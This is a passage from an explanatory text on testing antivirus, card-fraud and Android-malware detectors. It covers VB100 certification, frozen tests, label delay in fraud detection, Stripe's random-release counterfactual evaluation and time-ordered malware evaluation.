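The lower mark can reasonably be defended, though. VB100 covers only static detection, in which the product inspects a file that the tester does not run. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* give the example of malware that its author has repackaged. A product may not recognize the new package but may stop the program once it unpacks itself and starts running. The grades also preserve most of the information, since Grade A+ still requires 99.5%. Buyers learn less than before from the certificate alone, but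 more if they read the grade. In either case, they cannot compare passes from different periods, because both the malware and the pass mark have changed.

Version 1.3 also put a time limit on certification, and version 1.4 kept it. A product lost its certified status after two failed tests in a row, or when its last pass was 180 days old. The two-failure rule is for products that have got worse, and the 180-day rule is for products that nobody has tested lately. An untested product may be as good as ever, but its old result is no longer evidence of that.

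Virus Bulletin has since replaced version 1.4. The 2025 tests followed version 1.6 (Virus Bulletin, 2024), and the 2026 tests follow version 1.7 (Virus Bulletin, 2025). *VB100 for vendors*, which summarises the current conditions, still allows a product to fail one quarterly test if it passes the next. A certificate also ends 60 days after the vendor's testing contract does. This summary doesn't mention the 180-day limit, though the 2026 plan warns that departing from the quarterly schedule may affect a product's status. The limit would hardly matter for a vendor that keeps to the schedule. By the time its last pass was 180 days old, the product would have been due for about two more tests, and it would lose the certificate anyway if it failed both.

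Using recent samples still leaves some problems. "Recent" means that Virus Bulletin came across the malware recently, and the FAQs say that the set deliberately includes threats of different ages. Testers also have to establish that each file is malicious. Under version 1.2, Virus Bulletin ran the samples through several antivirus engines and went by the consensus, checking doubtful cases manually. This is quick, but it probably underrepresents the newest malware, because a file that no engine recognizes yet can't produce a consensus. If testers discard such files, they remove some of the hardest cases and every product looks a little better.

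Marx and Dessmann remarked that the WildList's owner sold certifications, and so had an interest in a test that products could pass. Vendors also pay Virus Bulletin for VB100. Virus Bulletin doesn't let a vendor make a public test private after a bad result, or a private test public after a good one. But a vendor can still buy a private test first and enter the public program only if its product does well.

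### Why disclosing the misses uses up a test

After each test, Virus Bulletin sends the vendor a list of hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file's contents, for the malware its product missed. The vendor can also ask for the files, within limits. Vendors need this information to check the result, because a "missed" file may be corrupted, or may be a nuisance program that the vendor has good reason not to call malware. Virus Bulletin gives them at least a week to object and removes samples when an objection succeeds, which makes the ground truth more accurate.

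Disclosure also makes the set useless for retesting that product. Suppose a product detects 90% of new malware and misses 200 of the 2,000 samples in a set. The vendor gets the hashes of those 200 and adds them to its blocklist in an afternoon. The product now scores 100% on the same set, but it still detects only 90% of the malware that appears the following week.

A more conscientious vendor might work out what the 200 files have in common and write rules that catch similar malware, raising its real detection rate to, say, 93%. It would also score 100% on the old set, so testers need new samples to tell it apart from a vendor that only copied out a list.

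If solving a technical problem means showing a vendor the samples, Virus Bulletin's rules allow it to postpone the test until it has a set that includes samples unknown to that vendor. Different products can share a set if they take the test at about the same time.

The organizers of the TREC spam trials kept their private mail usable by disclosing only the results. Antivirus testers would find this hard to copy because many products contact the vendor's servers while they scan. Testing these products offline misrepresents them, but testing them online may let the vendor see the samples. Testers can accept this disclosure because malware is plentiful enough for them to get 2,000 new samples every month if they need them.

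### Frozen tests

A test of an up-to-date product can't show why the product detected a file. The product may have a general rule that fits the file, or the vendor may have received the file a week earlier and added a signature for it. Today's customers get the same protection either way, but people who encountered the file in its first hours were protected only if the general rule already existed.

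A frozen test separates the two cases. Testers take a product as it stood on a set date, block all later updates and try it on malware that appeared afterwards. This applies the idea of a time-ordered test in machine-learning research to a finished product. Virus Bulletin's version was the Reactive and Proactive (RAP) test. Global Security Mag's *Latest VB100 results on Windows Server 2008* describes its four sets of samples. Three sets, one for each of the three weeks before vendors submitted their products, contained malware first seen that week and measured how quickly vendors reacted to new threats. The fourth contained malware first seen in the week after submission, so the product could not have included a signature for it.

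Two hypothetical products both detect 95% of the malware from three weeks before submission, but on malware from the week after, one detects 75% and the other 40%. A test that used current updates and samples a few weeks old would rate them equally, although the second product depends far more on its vendor having already seen each threat. If testers ran the same frozen copy of a product on each later week's malware, they would also have a fixed reference, like SpamAssassin's hand-written rules in the study of X's mail.

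Marx and Dessmann had proposed something similar for the WildList. They wanted testers to archive each product's updates, wait for the list to come out, and then test the product as it had stood at the end of the month the list covered. This would have shown whether users had been safe at the time, and vendors could not have prepared for the test by studying the list. They admitted that the method would be of little use until the list reflected real threats.

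The objection to frozen tests is that nobody uses a product that way. Vendors have moved much of their detection to their own servers (the cloud), which the product queries when it finds an unfamiliar file. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) gives a good reason for this, which is that malware authors can't adapt as quickly to detection rules they don't have on their own machines. A frozen test cuts the connection to those servers and so disables part of the product. Virus Bulletin's older procedures let vendors withdraw from the frozen tests for this reason, which left gaps in the comparison.

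The March 2026 results from AV-Comparatives, an independent testing lab, show how much the connection matters. The lab scanned 10,000 malware samples with 20 consumer products, first offline and then online, and ran whatever the scans had missed. These four products illustrate the range:

| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Blocked in the end, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% |
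| Quick Heal | 70.4% | 88.3% | 99.50% |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% | 99.97% |
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% |

This was not a frozen test, because every product had its latest updates, but it gives an idea of how misleading an offline ranking can be. McAfee's product was well below average offline, but with an internet connection it blocked all but three of the 10,000 samples. The objection to frozen tests seems right for somebody choosing a product for a connected computer.

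The rates in the last column may not show how well products detect new malware, which is what frozen tests measured. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested at the beginning of March, so vendors had about a month to deal with even the newest samples. A product that detected 99.97% of this malware in March could have detected much less of it on the day it appeared. The better substitute for a frozen test is to leave the product connected and test it on threats as they appear, as AV-Comparatives does in a separate test with malware from live web addresses. This covers new threats without disabling part of the product, but like a test on live mail, it can't be repeated under the same conditions.

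Virus Bulletin retired the RAP test with version 1.1, saying that the test's relevance had gradually decreased. It also called the output hard to interpret. The Diversity Test replaced it, using products with current updates and full internet access. The new test covered a broader range of malware but did not measure how well a product would handle threats its vendor had not yet seen.

The latest AV-Comparatives results also show signs of saturation, meaning that scores are too close to the limit to separate products. Fourteen of the 20 products were in the top group, with two to nine misses each. False alarms separated the products more than misses did. F-Secure and TotalAV had the best protection rate but got a lower award because each raised 19 false alarms. Several products also share an engine (three products besides Bitdefender's own use its engine, for example), so there were fewer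 than 20 independent results.

Since 2026, AV-Comparatives has tried to keep the set informative by starting with slightly more than 10,000 samples and discarding some that every product detected, oldest first, until 10,000 are left. This barely changes the scores. A product that misses 20 of 10,200 samples has a miss rate of 0.196%, which rises to 0.200% after the lab discards 200 samples. Discarding many more of these samples would make the set better at separating products, but the scores would no longer estimate how much of the malware in circulation a product stops.

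### Who supplies the samples now

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of security vendors and testing labs, has run two successors to the WildList. Zwienenberg, Ford and Wegele introduced the surviving one in *The Real Time Threat List* (2013), arguing that the WildList trailed too far behind current threats for effective testing. They built the new list on a system that the vendor Avira already used for sharing samples.

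The other was the ThreatList. AMTSO created it after the WildList ended and invited the old WildList reporters to join. AMTSO's *ThreatList License Agreement* (2023) sets out its terms of use. In its launch announcement, AMTSO encouraged reporters to send only their most prevalent samples and previously unknown threats. Testers needed approval from an oversight board to get access. The samples were selected and volunteers were in charge, so the ThreatList was closer to the WildList than the Real-Time Threat List was. After trials and outreach through 2024 and 2025, AMTSO halted the project and planned to move its key features to the Real-Time Threat List. AMTSO gives no reason, so the halt alone doesn't establish that a selective list run by volunteers can no longer work, although the WildList's trouble with inactive reporters also suggests this.

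The Real-Time Threat List receives about 75,000 submissions a month, according to AMTSO's *The Real Time Threat List (RTTL)* (2025). Members must upload at least 200 samples a day to get full access to everybody else's. Marx and Dessmann had recommended this kind of exchange in 2007, with benefits for people who report and fewer for those who stop. AMTSO says nearly 30% of new samples appear on the list before they appear in any other source. About 90% of the samples are malicious, so roughly 7,500 a month are not. A tester who used the feed unchecked would count it as a miss when a product correctly classified one of those files as clean.

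Some of the WildList's problems remain. Public and private emergency response teams, which have no antivirus product to sell, contribute only 225 to 800 of the about 18,500 samples a week (1% to 4%). Independent researchers add some, but security companies presumably supply most of the rest, so the industry still provides much of the material for tests of its own products. Members also receive the feed, so a test based on it partly measures how fast a vendor processes samples it has already been given. This was also true of WildList tests, but vendors now have much less time to prepare.

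The list is meant to support testing labs and certifications and to help vendors share intelligence. AV-Comparatives' *Certification Tests* name it as their source of malware. In February 2026, AMTSO (2026) was reviewing the final comments on a plan for a major expansion.

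## Card fraud: answers that come late or never come

Antivirus testers can take a file apart and decide whether it is malicious before they try any product on it, but nobody can do that with a card payment. A thief using a stolen card number may type in the same details as the card's owner would, and often only the owner can say who made the payment. Owners tend to find out from their statements, days or weeks later, and some never check. The time between a detector's decision and the arrival of the correct answer is called label delay. Card companies face it in practice, while the TREC organizers simulated it by holding back answers they already had.

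### A hundred alerts a day

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues modeled how a working fraud department learns which payments were fraudulent in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015). Most earlier research had assumed that the correct label for every payment was available almost at once. The group's longer study, *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), describes the process in practice. Payments first face automatic checks on the PIN and the balance, then hand-written rules that refuse the most obvious frauds. More rules and a classifier then score the payments that went through, and investigators phone the holders of the cards with the highest scores. If a card turns out to be compromised, they block it and review its other recent payments.

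If investigators can handle k alerts a day, they check the k payments that the classifier scores as most likely to be fraudulent. Their findings, called feedback, come back the same day. The labels for all the day's payments arrive δ days later. A payment counts as fraud if the cardholder has disputed it by then, and as genuine if nobody has. A fraud that both the classifier and the cardholder miss therefore enters the records as genuine.

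The main experiments set k to 100 and δ to seven days. In the data from late 2013, European cardholders made about 160,000 online payments a day, and about 304 of them were fraudulent. The investigators could check one payment in 1,600. (The fixed delay is a simplification, since real disputes trickle in and some take much longer than a week.)

### Why the checked alerts are a biased sample

Investigators' feedback is a fraud classifier's only source of recent labels, but the classifier's own alerts determine which payments they check. Fraud made up 0.19% of all payments in the 2013 data, and about 70% of the alerts from the best method. A classifier trained only on alerts would learn mostly to tell fraud from suspicious-looking legitimate purchases, and would see few ordinary ones. It would also be slow to learn about a new kind of fraud that it scored as safe, because those payments would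 rarely reach an investigator.

In the active mode of the TREC trials, filters did well by requesting labels for the messages whose classification was least certain. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues rule out this approach for card fraud because they expect investigators to ignore requests to call about payments that are probably genuine, since each of these calls would replace one about a likely fraud.

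Statisticians have a standard correction for biased samples, called importance weighting, which gives more influence to the training cases that the selection process underrepresents. Let s be 1 if a payment is in the feedback and 0 if it isn't. A payment with features x and class y then gets the weight

w = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y).

A payment that was unlikely to enter the sample gets a large weight, because it stands for many similar payments that stayed out. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied this weighting to a classifier trained on feedback, and it made the alerts worse. The share of alerts that were fraudulent fell from 73% to 59% on the 2013 data, and from 73% to 68% on data from 2014 and 2015. They attribute this to the riskiest payments being the most likely to enter the feedback and so getting the smallest weights, which means the cases that matter most have the least influence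 on training. As a check, they replaced the feedback with a random selection of payments above €500, and the weighting worked on that sample.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the weighted classifier used a different version of the learning algorithm. A more basic problem is that weighting cannot make up for payments that had no chance of entering the sample. The investigators take only the top 100, so a payment far down the list is left out unless its card raises an alert for another reason.

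### Two classifiers, trained apart

The delayed labels don't have this bias, because they cover all payments, but they are out of date when they arrive. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore train one classifier on the feedback and another on the delayed labels, and average the two estimates:

P(fraud | x) = α · P_feedback(fraud | x) + (1 − α) · P_delayed(fraud | x), with α = 0.5.

The obvious alternative is to pool all the labeled payments and train a single classifier. In the 2015 experiment, that meant adding 700 investigated alerts to about 2.5 million delayed payments, where they had little influence. Averaging gives the feedback half the say, however small it is. (The 2017 study also tried choosing the best α for each day with hindsight. This hardly improved on 0.5.)

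In the 2015 experiment, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that 56.3% of the pooled classifier's alerts were frauds on the 2013 data, against 69.7% for the averaged pair. On a shorter set from 2014 the figures were 55.9% and 65.7%. The 2017 study added a much longer stretch, with 54.8 million payments over 296 days. It also included a classifier that no company could have, which learned the correct label of every payment from the past week without any delay. These are its results on the longer data:

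| What the classifier learned from | Frauds among the alerts | Fraudulent cards among the 100 checked | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed labels, trained apart | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Every label from the past week, without delay | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Feedback and delayed labels, pooled | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |

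The table gives a fairly direct measure of the effect of label delay. The classifier with every label from the past week and the one with only delayed labels learned from almost the same number of days. The main difference is that the second classifier's days were a week older, and it did six percentage points worse. More surprisingly, a small, biased set of fresh labels produced better alerts than a complete set. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think this is because the feedback consists of payments as risky as the ones the classifier has to rank.

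To see how much drift there was, the paper also tests a classifier trained only on the first 15 days of data. With a label delay of 15 days, 23% of the cards it flagged in the longer dataset were fraudulent, compared with 24% for a classifier retrained every day on delayed labels. In the 2013 data the figures were 20% and 24%. One passage in the paper puts the frozen classifier ahead, but the paper's results and argument show the reverse. The paper treats the gap as confirmation of drift, but the gap is small, which suggests that retraining on old labels alone achieves little. The averaged pair reached 38% in both periods.

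This was a replay, like the TREC trials. Each classifier raised its own alerts, and the program looked up the answers that investigators would have found. Fraudsters often use a stolen card several times, so a classifier that saw card numbers could have raised its score in the replay by memorizing which cards were bad. That wouldn't help in practice, because the company blocks a card after the first detection, so the authors removed the card numbers. They could do less about frauds that nobody had reported, which the records list as genuine transactions.

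### Scoring only what somebody will check

The last column of the table gives AUC, the area under the ROC curve, where higher is better. TREC instead reported the area above the curve, as 1-ROCA%, where lower is better. The classifier trained only on feedback has the lowest AUC of the five but ranks second on alerts, ahead of the classifier with every label, which has the highest AUC and ranks third.

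The two measures disagree because AUC depends on the order of all 160,000 payments in a day. A classifier can improve its AUC by ranking the bottom 100,000 better, which doesn't change the alerts investigators check. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer to measure precision as the fraction of frauds among the top k payments, where k is the number of alerts investigators have time to check. They add that investigators may ignore further alerts if too many turn out to be false, so low precision can lead them to miss frauds as well as waste phone calls.

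A fraudulent card often has several fraudulent payments, and one phone call deals with all of them. The 2017 study therefore also counts cards, which is why the third column of its results is much lower than the second.

Precision among alerts leaves out the frauds that nobody checked. With 304 frauds and 100 alerts a day, even perfect alerts would cover only about a third of the frauds. Precision also varies with the base rate of fraud. Every classifier scored highest in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and scored low in October 2014, which had the fewest.

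The paper offers a partial correction, which divides the score by the best score possible that day. If investigators check 100 cards and find that 40 are fraudulent, the plain score is 0.4. If only 50 cards were fraudulent that day, the best possible score was 0.5, so the corrected score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But a company learns how many cards were fraudulent only after the label delay, so it can use the corrected score to compare methods on past data and has to use the plain score for daily operations.

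### Whether faster learning helps

A victim may report a fraudulent payment within days, but a payment is labeled genuine only after the time for complaints has run out. It seems wasteful to hold the early fraud reports until the other labels arrive, since a classifier that updates with each new label could learn from them immediately.

Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, tested this on bank transfers. When a customer adds an account to send money to, the classifier estimates the chance that fraudsters will use that account within 30 days. Most fraudulent accounts are discovered within a few days, and the bank labels any account not identified as fraudulent after 30 days as genuine. The data covered about 6.5 million accounts added from September 2021 to August 2022, about one in 1,000 of them fraudulent.

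They scored each month by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.1% here. The best classifier that learned from each label as it arrived averaged 14.2% over eight months. XGBoost, a standard method that builds many small decision trees, averaged 19.2% when they retrained it every month on the latest month of labels, and reached 23.4% with the latest three months.

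Continuous learning did worse even with the early fraud reports. The two kinds of classifier use different algorithms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of updating speed, but the results within XGBoost are easier to interpret. A version trained once on three months of data and never updated averaged 19.9%, slightly better than the one that started afresh every month. A month contained only about 540 frauds, so discarding older frauds did more harm than training on outdated ones. In March the version without updates even beat the one retrained on three months of data, by 33.8% to 32.0%. Amekoe and colleagues interpret this as a sign that old fraud schemes come back.

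They also generated artificial data with controlled drift and delay. Both kinds of classifier recovered more slowly from a change when delays were longer, though the effect was small when the change was slight. Neither kind can learn from an answer before it arrives, and Mastercard has built a system to give warning during that wait.

### When the detector removes its own evidence

The classifier in the Dal Pozzolo model scores payments that have already gone through, so the cardholder can still dispute any of them. A blocked payment never appears on a statement, so the cardholder has nothing to dispute and nobody learns whether the payment was fraudulent.

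Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, uses a classifier to block charges before they go through. In the abstract for a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Michael Manapat of Stripe wrote that a company that does this can't measure how often its blocks are right and has fewer frauds to train its next model on. The remaining frauds are the ones the current model misses.

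A later talk with the same title, Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), describes two rounds of training a model. At the end of December 2013, a team trains a classifier on payments from January to September and checks it on payments from October. It leaves out the last 60 days because disputes over those payments are still coming in. The results look good, so the team starts blocking every charge that scores above 50. A year later, it repeats the procedure with the same features and algorithm, and the results are much worse.

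Manapat agrees that fraudsters adapt, but says that this doesn't explain such a dramatic fall. For a year, the first model had blocked the frauds it could recognize, so the new data contained mostly frauds that it couldn't. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk from Stripe, Senthil Nathan warns that a model trained on such data and then deployed would "forget" how to detect the fraud that its predecessor had been stopping.

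The result can occur even if nobody reacts to the model, though it looks like adversarial drift, as with the lender that saw repayments only from the applicants it accepted.

### Letting some blocked charges through

Stripe dealt with this by letting through a small random share of the charges it would have blocked and waiting for the outcome. Manapat illustrates the method with invented numbers. Out of a million charges, 900,000 score below 50 and go through as usual, and 10,000 of these prove fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50. Stripe lets 5% of them (5,000) through, and 4,000 of those prove fraudulent.

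The estimated precision is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. To estimate recall, each released charge must be counted 20 times, because Stripe released one in 20. The 4,000 observed frauds therefore represent about 80,000. Adding the 10,000 frauds below the threshold gives a total of 90,000, of which the model catches an estimated 89%. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 4,000 out of 14,000, or only 29%.

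But releasing the same share of charges at every score wastes money. Letting through a charge that scores 100 teaches the company little, because the charge is almost certainly fraudulent. Outcomes are more informative near 50, where the model's prediction is uncertain. Stripe therefore lowered the probability of release as the score rose, from a fairly high value just above 50 to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100. For each charge it recorded the score, the probability of release, the action the score would normally have triggered and what actually happened.

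With varying probabilities, each released charge needs its own multiplier. Let y be 1 if a charge is fraudulent and 0 if it is legitimate, and let p be the probability that Stripe lets it through. If the charge goes through, count it as y/p. If Stripe blocks it, count it as 0. On average, the charge then contributes

p × (y/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = y,

which is exactly what it would have contributed if Stripe had seen every outcome. Adding up these counts over all charges gives an estimate of the total number of frauds that is correct on average. The same weight of 1/p works for legitimate charges. Precision and recall are ratios of such totals, so they come out close to the truth when there are enough charges. The method fails if p is 0 for any kind of charge, since then no outcome of that kind is ever recorded.

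Manapat's example has four charges that went through:

| Score | Probability of going through | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Fraud | 1 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 0.2 | Fraud | 5 |

Another charge scored 55 and had a 0.3 probability of being let through, but it was not selected in the random draw. It stayed blocked, so it is left out of the calculation.

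The two charges above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which fraud accounts for 5, so blocking charges above 50 has an estimated precision of 5/9, or 56%. Fraud has a total weight of 6, of which 5 is above 50, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. Without the weights, both figures would have been 50%.

Engineers can use the same four rows to evaluate rules that Stripe never used. Blocking above 40 would have a precision of 6/10 and a recall of 1, while blocking above 62 would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/6. An ordinary live experiment, in which some customers get the old model and some the new, compares only the models that the company deploys. With a log of random releases, engineers can test any number of new models on the same data. They can also train models on the log, using the same weights so that the frauds the old model blocked are represented in the right proportion.

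This is importance weighting, the same method that made the alerts worse in the study by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. Stripe could use it because it chose the probabilities itself, recorded them and kept them all above zero. Investigators who always check the top 100 give every lower-ranked case a zero probability of being checked.

### How a few charges can swing the result

The weighted estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate may be far off. The weighted count for one fraudulent charge has variance (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of release, and this grows quickly as p shrinks. Manapat's first example has 80,000 frauds above the threshold. If Stripe decides about each one independently, then at a release rate of 5%, about 4,000 get through, and the estimate of 80,000 has a standard error of about 1,200. At a rate of one in 10,000, about eight get through, and the standard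 error is about 28,000.

Stripe ran into this problem when it began to track precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, and the estimates jumped up and down. If one in 10,000 charges with a score of 100 is let through, each of those let through has a weight of 10,000, so the estimate jumps when one enters the window and again when it leaves. A sudden drop in recall could therefore look like a new attack when only one charge has entered or left the window.

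Manapat recommends bootstrapping to show the uncertainty. This means drawing a new sample of the same size from the recorded charges, with repeats allowed, recalculating precision and recall, and repeating the process about 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how far to trust the estimate. With only the four charges above, about 32% of the samples would leave out the fraud that scored 65, making recall zero or impossible to calculate. Tens of millions of rows give a much more useful spread, but bootstrapping still only resamples outcomes that Stripe has seen. If a rare type of fraud scores close to 100 and none of it happens to get through, the error bars won't account for it.

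The calculation also assumes that charges are independent, and Manapat admits that they probably aren't. A fraudster whose card fails will often try it again. If Stripe made a new random draw for each attempt, with a 5% chance of release, somebody who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one charge through. The recorded probability of 5% would understate that chance. His solution is to draw once per payment session and let through either all of its charges or none.

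### What it costs, and the fraud it still misses

Random release deliberately lets some fraud through for the sake of measurement. In the example with a 5% release rate, it lets through 4,000 frauds that the model would have stopped, which is 40% more than the 10,000 it misses anyway. It also lets 1,000 honest customers complete their purchases. Manapat suggests setting a budget for the deliberate fraud. A risk team might allow $10,000 a month, and with the falling release curve, most of that goes to payments near the threshold. Merchants normally bear the loss when a cardholder disputes a charge, so a payment company that runs this experiment does so at their expense unless it compensates them.

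Releasing very few of the highest-scoring charges saves money, but it makes the model's mistakes harder to detect. A model may give some honest customers high fraud scores. In *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe* (2025), McKenzie, who lives partly in Japan and partly in the United States, describes repeatedly running into rules that treat purchases from abroad as suspicious. If a model gave such customers scores near 100 and the system released one in 10,000 of their charges, it would have to block thousands of those charges before it was likely to record a single mistake.

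Even when a charge goes through, fraud stays hidden if the cardholder doesn't notice it. The record then shows a legitimate payment, and the weight given to that payment may multiply the error many times. The card's bank can also refuse a charge that Stripe has released, which again leaves no outcome to learn from.

Card testing is even harder to measure. Criminals with a list of stolen card numbers try tiny charges, often a few cents, to find which cards still work. Emily Sands, who leads Stripe's data and machine-learning organization, told McKenzie that others guess card numbers until one succeeds. The serious theft comes later, often at another shop. The card networks never supply labels for card testing, so Stripe had to develop its own ways to label these charges.

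Manapat describes the goal as an estimate of the payments that would exist without any blocking, but the weights can't fully reconstruct them. Random release shows only the outcomes of payments that people attempted while Stripe was blocking. The blocked charges don't include attempts by fraudsters who had given up on Stripe's merchants or had already changed their methods to get a low score. In the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, a new model's score on these data is still a decoupled risk, and fraudsters can quickly make it obsolete. McKenzie describes professional fraudsters who look at Tuesday's results and try something else on Wednesday.

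### What payment companies do now

Senthil Nathan said in a 2018 talk that Stripe had used two approaches to estimating what would have happened to blocked charges, and had found one of them more effective. It is less clear whether Stripe still lets some blocked charges through at random. According to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, a recent article based on what Stripe's engineers have made public, the company still needs such estimates and has developed proprietary techniques for them. These could include random release, but Stripe would have reason to keep its techniques secret either way, since fraudsters would want to know the odds of a blocked charge being let through.

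Stripe does experiment on live payments in other ways. Sands described algorithms that retry failed payments at different times and by different routes, and learn from the results. Stripe's recent guide *Optimizing payments at scale* says that the company treats its response to a risky payment as a contextual bandit problem, in which a program chooses among several actions and learns from the outcome of the one it took. The program therefore has to try some actions that don't currently look best. Stripe's options include a CAPTCHA, which is meant to stop bots, and 3D Secure, in which the card's bank asks the customer to prove who they are.

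These milder responses can supply part of the missing evidence without Stripe having to accept a likely fraud. A customer who passes the bank's check is probably the cardholder, but Stripe learns much less when a customer fails. According to the guide, few customers complete the check with many American banks, so an abandoned payment may only mean that the customer found the process annoying.

Stripe publishes figures that depend on these estimates. Stripe's *How we built it* (2023) says that its fraud system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. The recent guide puts wrongly blocked payments below 0.05%. Fraud is so rare that even if the system caught all of it, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate at the 0.1% rate, and about a third at 0.05%. Stripe doesn't explain how it arrived at either rate, and nobody can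 observe them directly because the blocked payments never went through.

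## Android malware: what happened when tests respected time

Fraud researchers depend on banks and payment companies for data, but Android malware researchers can use AndroZoo, a University of Luxembourg archive of more than 25 million apps from Google Play and other app stores. Its maintainers submit each app to VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. Researchers usually treat an app as harmless if no engine flags it and as malware if at least four do, and exclude the rest. The results for a new app can take about a year to stabilize, but those for older apps already have, so researchers can test detectors on years of past apps in order of release, using settled labels.

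Many Android malware studies shuffled their apps instead of training on older ones and testing on newer ones, and some reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that scores like these were inflated, and they included some of their own earlier work in the criticism.

### Relatives in the training set

Malware authors usually modify existing programs instead of writing new ones from scratch, and analysts group the related programs into families. A classifier trained on one member of a family will often recognize others, but this helps only after somebody has caught and labeled the first one.

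Suppose a malware family first appears in 2018 and a dataset contains ten samples of it. In tenfold cross-validation, when one sample is tested, on average about eight of the other nine are in the training set. A scanner trained in 2017 would have had none of them. Cormack and Lynam had objected to shuffling spam for the same reason, but with malware the effect can span years.

### Three rules

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

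1. All the training apps are older than all the test apps. This keeps the classifier from learning about malware that didn't exist yet.
2. In each test period, the malware and the harmless apps date from the same time. Researchers often take them from different collections. If the harmless apps are newer, they may call Android functions that didn't exist when the malware came out, and the classifier can get a good score by telling new apps from old ones.
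3. The share of malware in the test set is close to the share in the real world. This prevents an unrealistic base rate from inflating precision, and F1 with it.

Earlier researchers had proposed the first rule, and the other two were new. The third is the hardest to follow because nobody knows the true share of Android apps that are malware. Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates between 6% and 18.8% and chose 10%.

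Taking the malware and the harmless apps from different periods, which breaks the second rule, can distort a score in either direction. Their study included Drebin, a 2014 classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests and the network addresses it contains. The mistake raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77. In a later, larger study, it lowered Drebin's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30.

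### How far the scores fell

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) carried out that larger study for an extended version of *TESSERACT*. They used 259,230 apps from January 2014 to December 2018, with about 10% malware in every month. In the time-ordered tests, classifiers learned from the apps of 2014 and had to classify those of the next four years. Besides Drebin, they tested DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. These are the F1 scores:

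| How the apps were split | Malware in training | Malware in test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| In time order | 10% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| At random | 90% | 90% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| In time order | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| In time order | 90% | 10% | 0.39 | 0.39 |

With 10% malware throughout, Drebin lost almost half its score and DeepDrebin more than half. The two tests also differ in the amount of training data, since a random split gives a classifier about four times as much. But that difference can't explain the decline within the time-ordered test, where the classifier stayed the same. Drebin's average monthly F1 was 0.72 in 2015, 0.51 in 2016, and 0.39 in both 2017 and 2018. At first the decline came from falling recall, while precision stayed stable for two years.

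The rows with 90% malware show why the third rule matters. Kan and colleagues reached that share by removing harmless apps from the test set, which raises precision and leaves recall about the same. A version of Drebin trained on 90% malware scored 0.39 on the realistic test set and 0.80 on the one with 90% malware. A researcher who put the apps in time order but used a test set with 90% malware would have reported 0.80 and might have concluded that drift was a minor problem.

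### One number for several years

A classifier tested over four years has 48 monthly scores, which makes it awkward to compare with another. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore introduced the area under time (AUT). Let f(k) be the score in month k, which may be F1, precision or recall, and let N be the number of months. Then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of (f(k) + f(k + 1))/2.

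Area under time (AUT) is the area under the line that joins a classifier's monthly scores, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1. For monthly F1 scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the averages of neighboring months are 0.7 and 0.5, so the AUT is (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6.

A classifier that improved from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8 would also get 0.6, so a single AUT can hide a decline. AUT also depends on when the test stops. DeepDrebin, a neural network, had seemed more robust than Drebin in the original study, which covered only two years of testing. Over the first 24 months, DeepDrebin had an AUT of 0.64 and Drebin 0.61, but over all 48 months DeepDrebin had 0.49 and Drebin 0.50.

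A small gain in AUT can also come with many more false alarms. Kan and colleagues adjusted the share of malware in the training set to get the best F1, which the rules allow, and chose 55% for Drebin. This raised Drebin's AUT over four years from 0.50 to 0.51 and reduced missed malware apps from 13,251 to 10,409, but it increased false alarms from 3,201 to 12,053.

### What retraining recovers

Kan and colleagues also retrained both classifiers every month, adding all the apps from the previous month. The AUT rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin, but this required labels for 201,490 apps. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labeling the four years of apps would take almost seven years.

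A cheaper method is to label only the apps about which the classifier is least certain, as the best filters did in the active mode of the TREC trials:

| Apps labeled each month | Total over four years | AUT, Drebin | AUT, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

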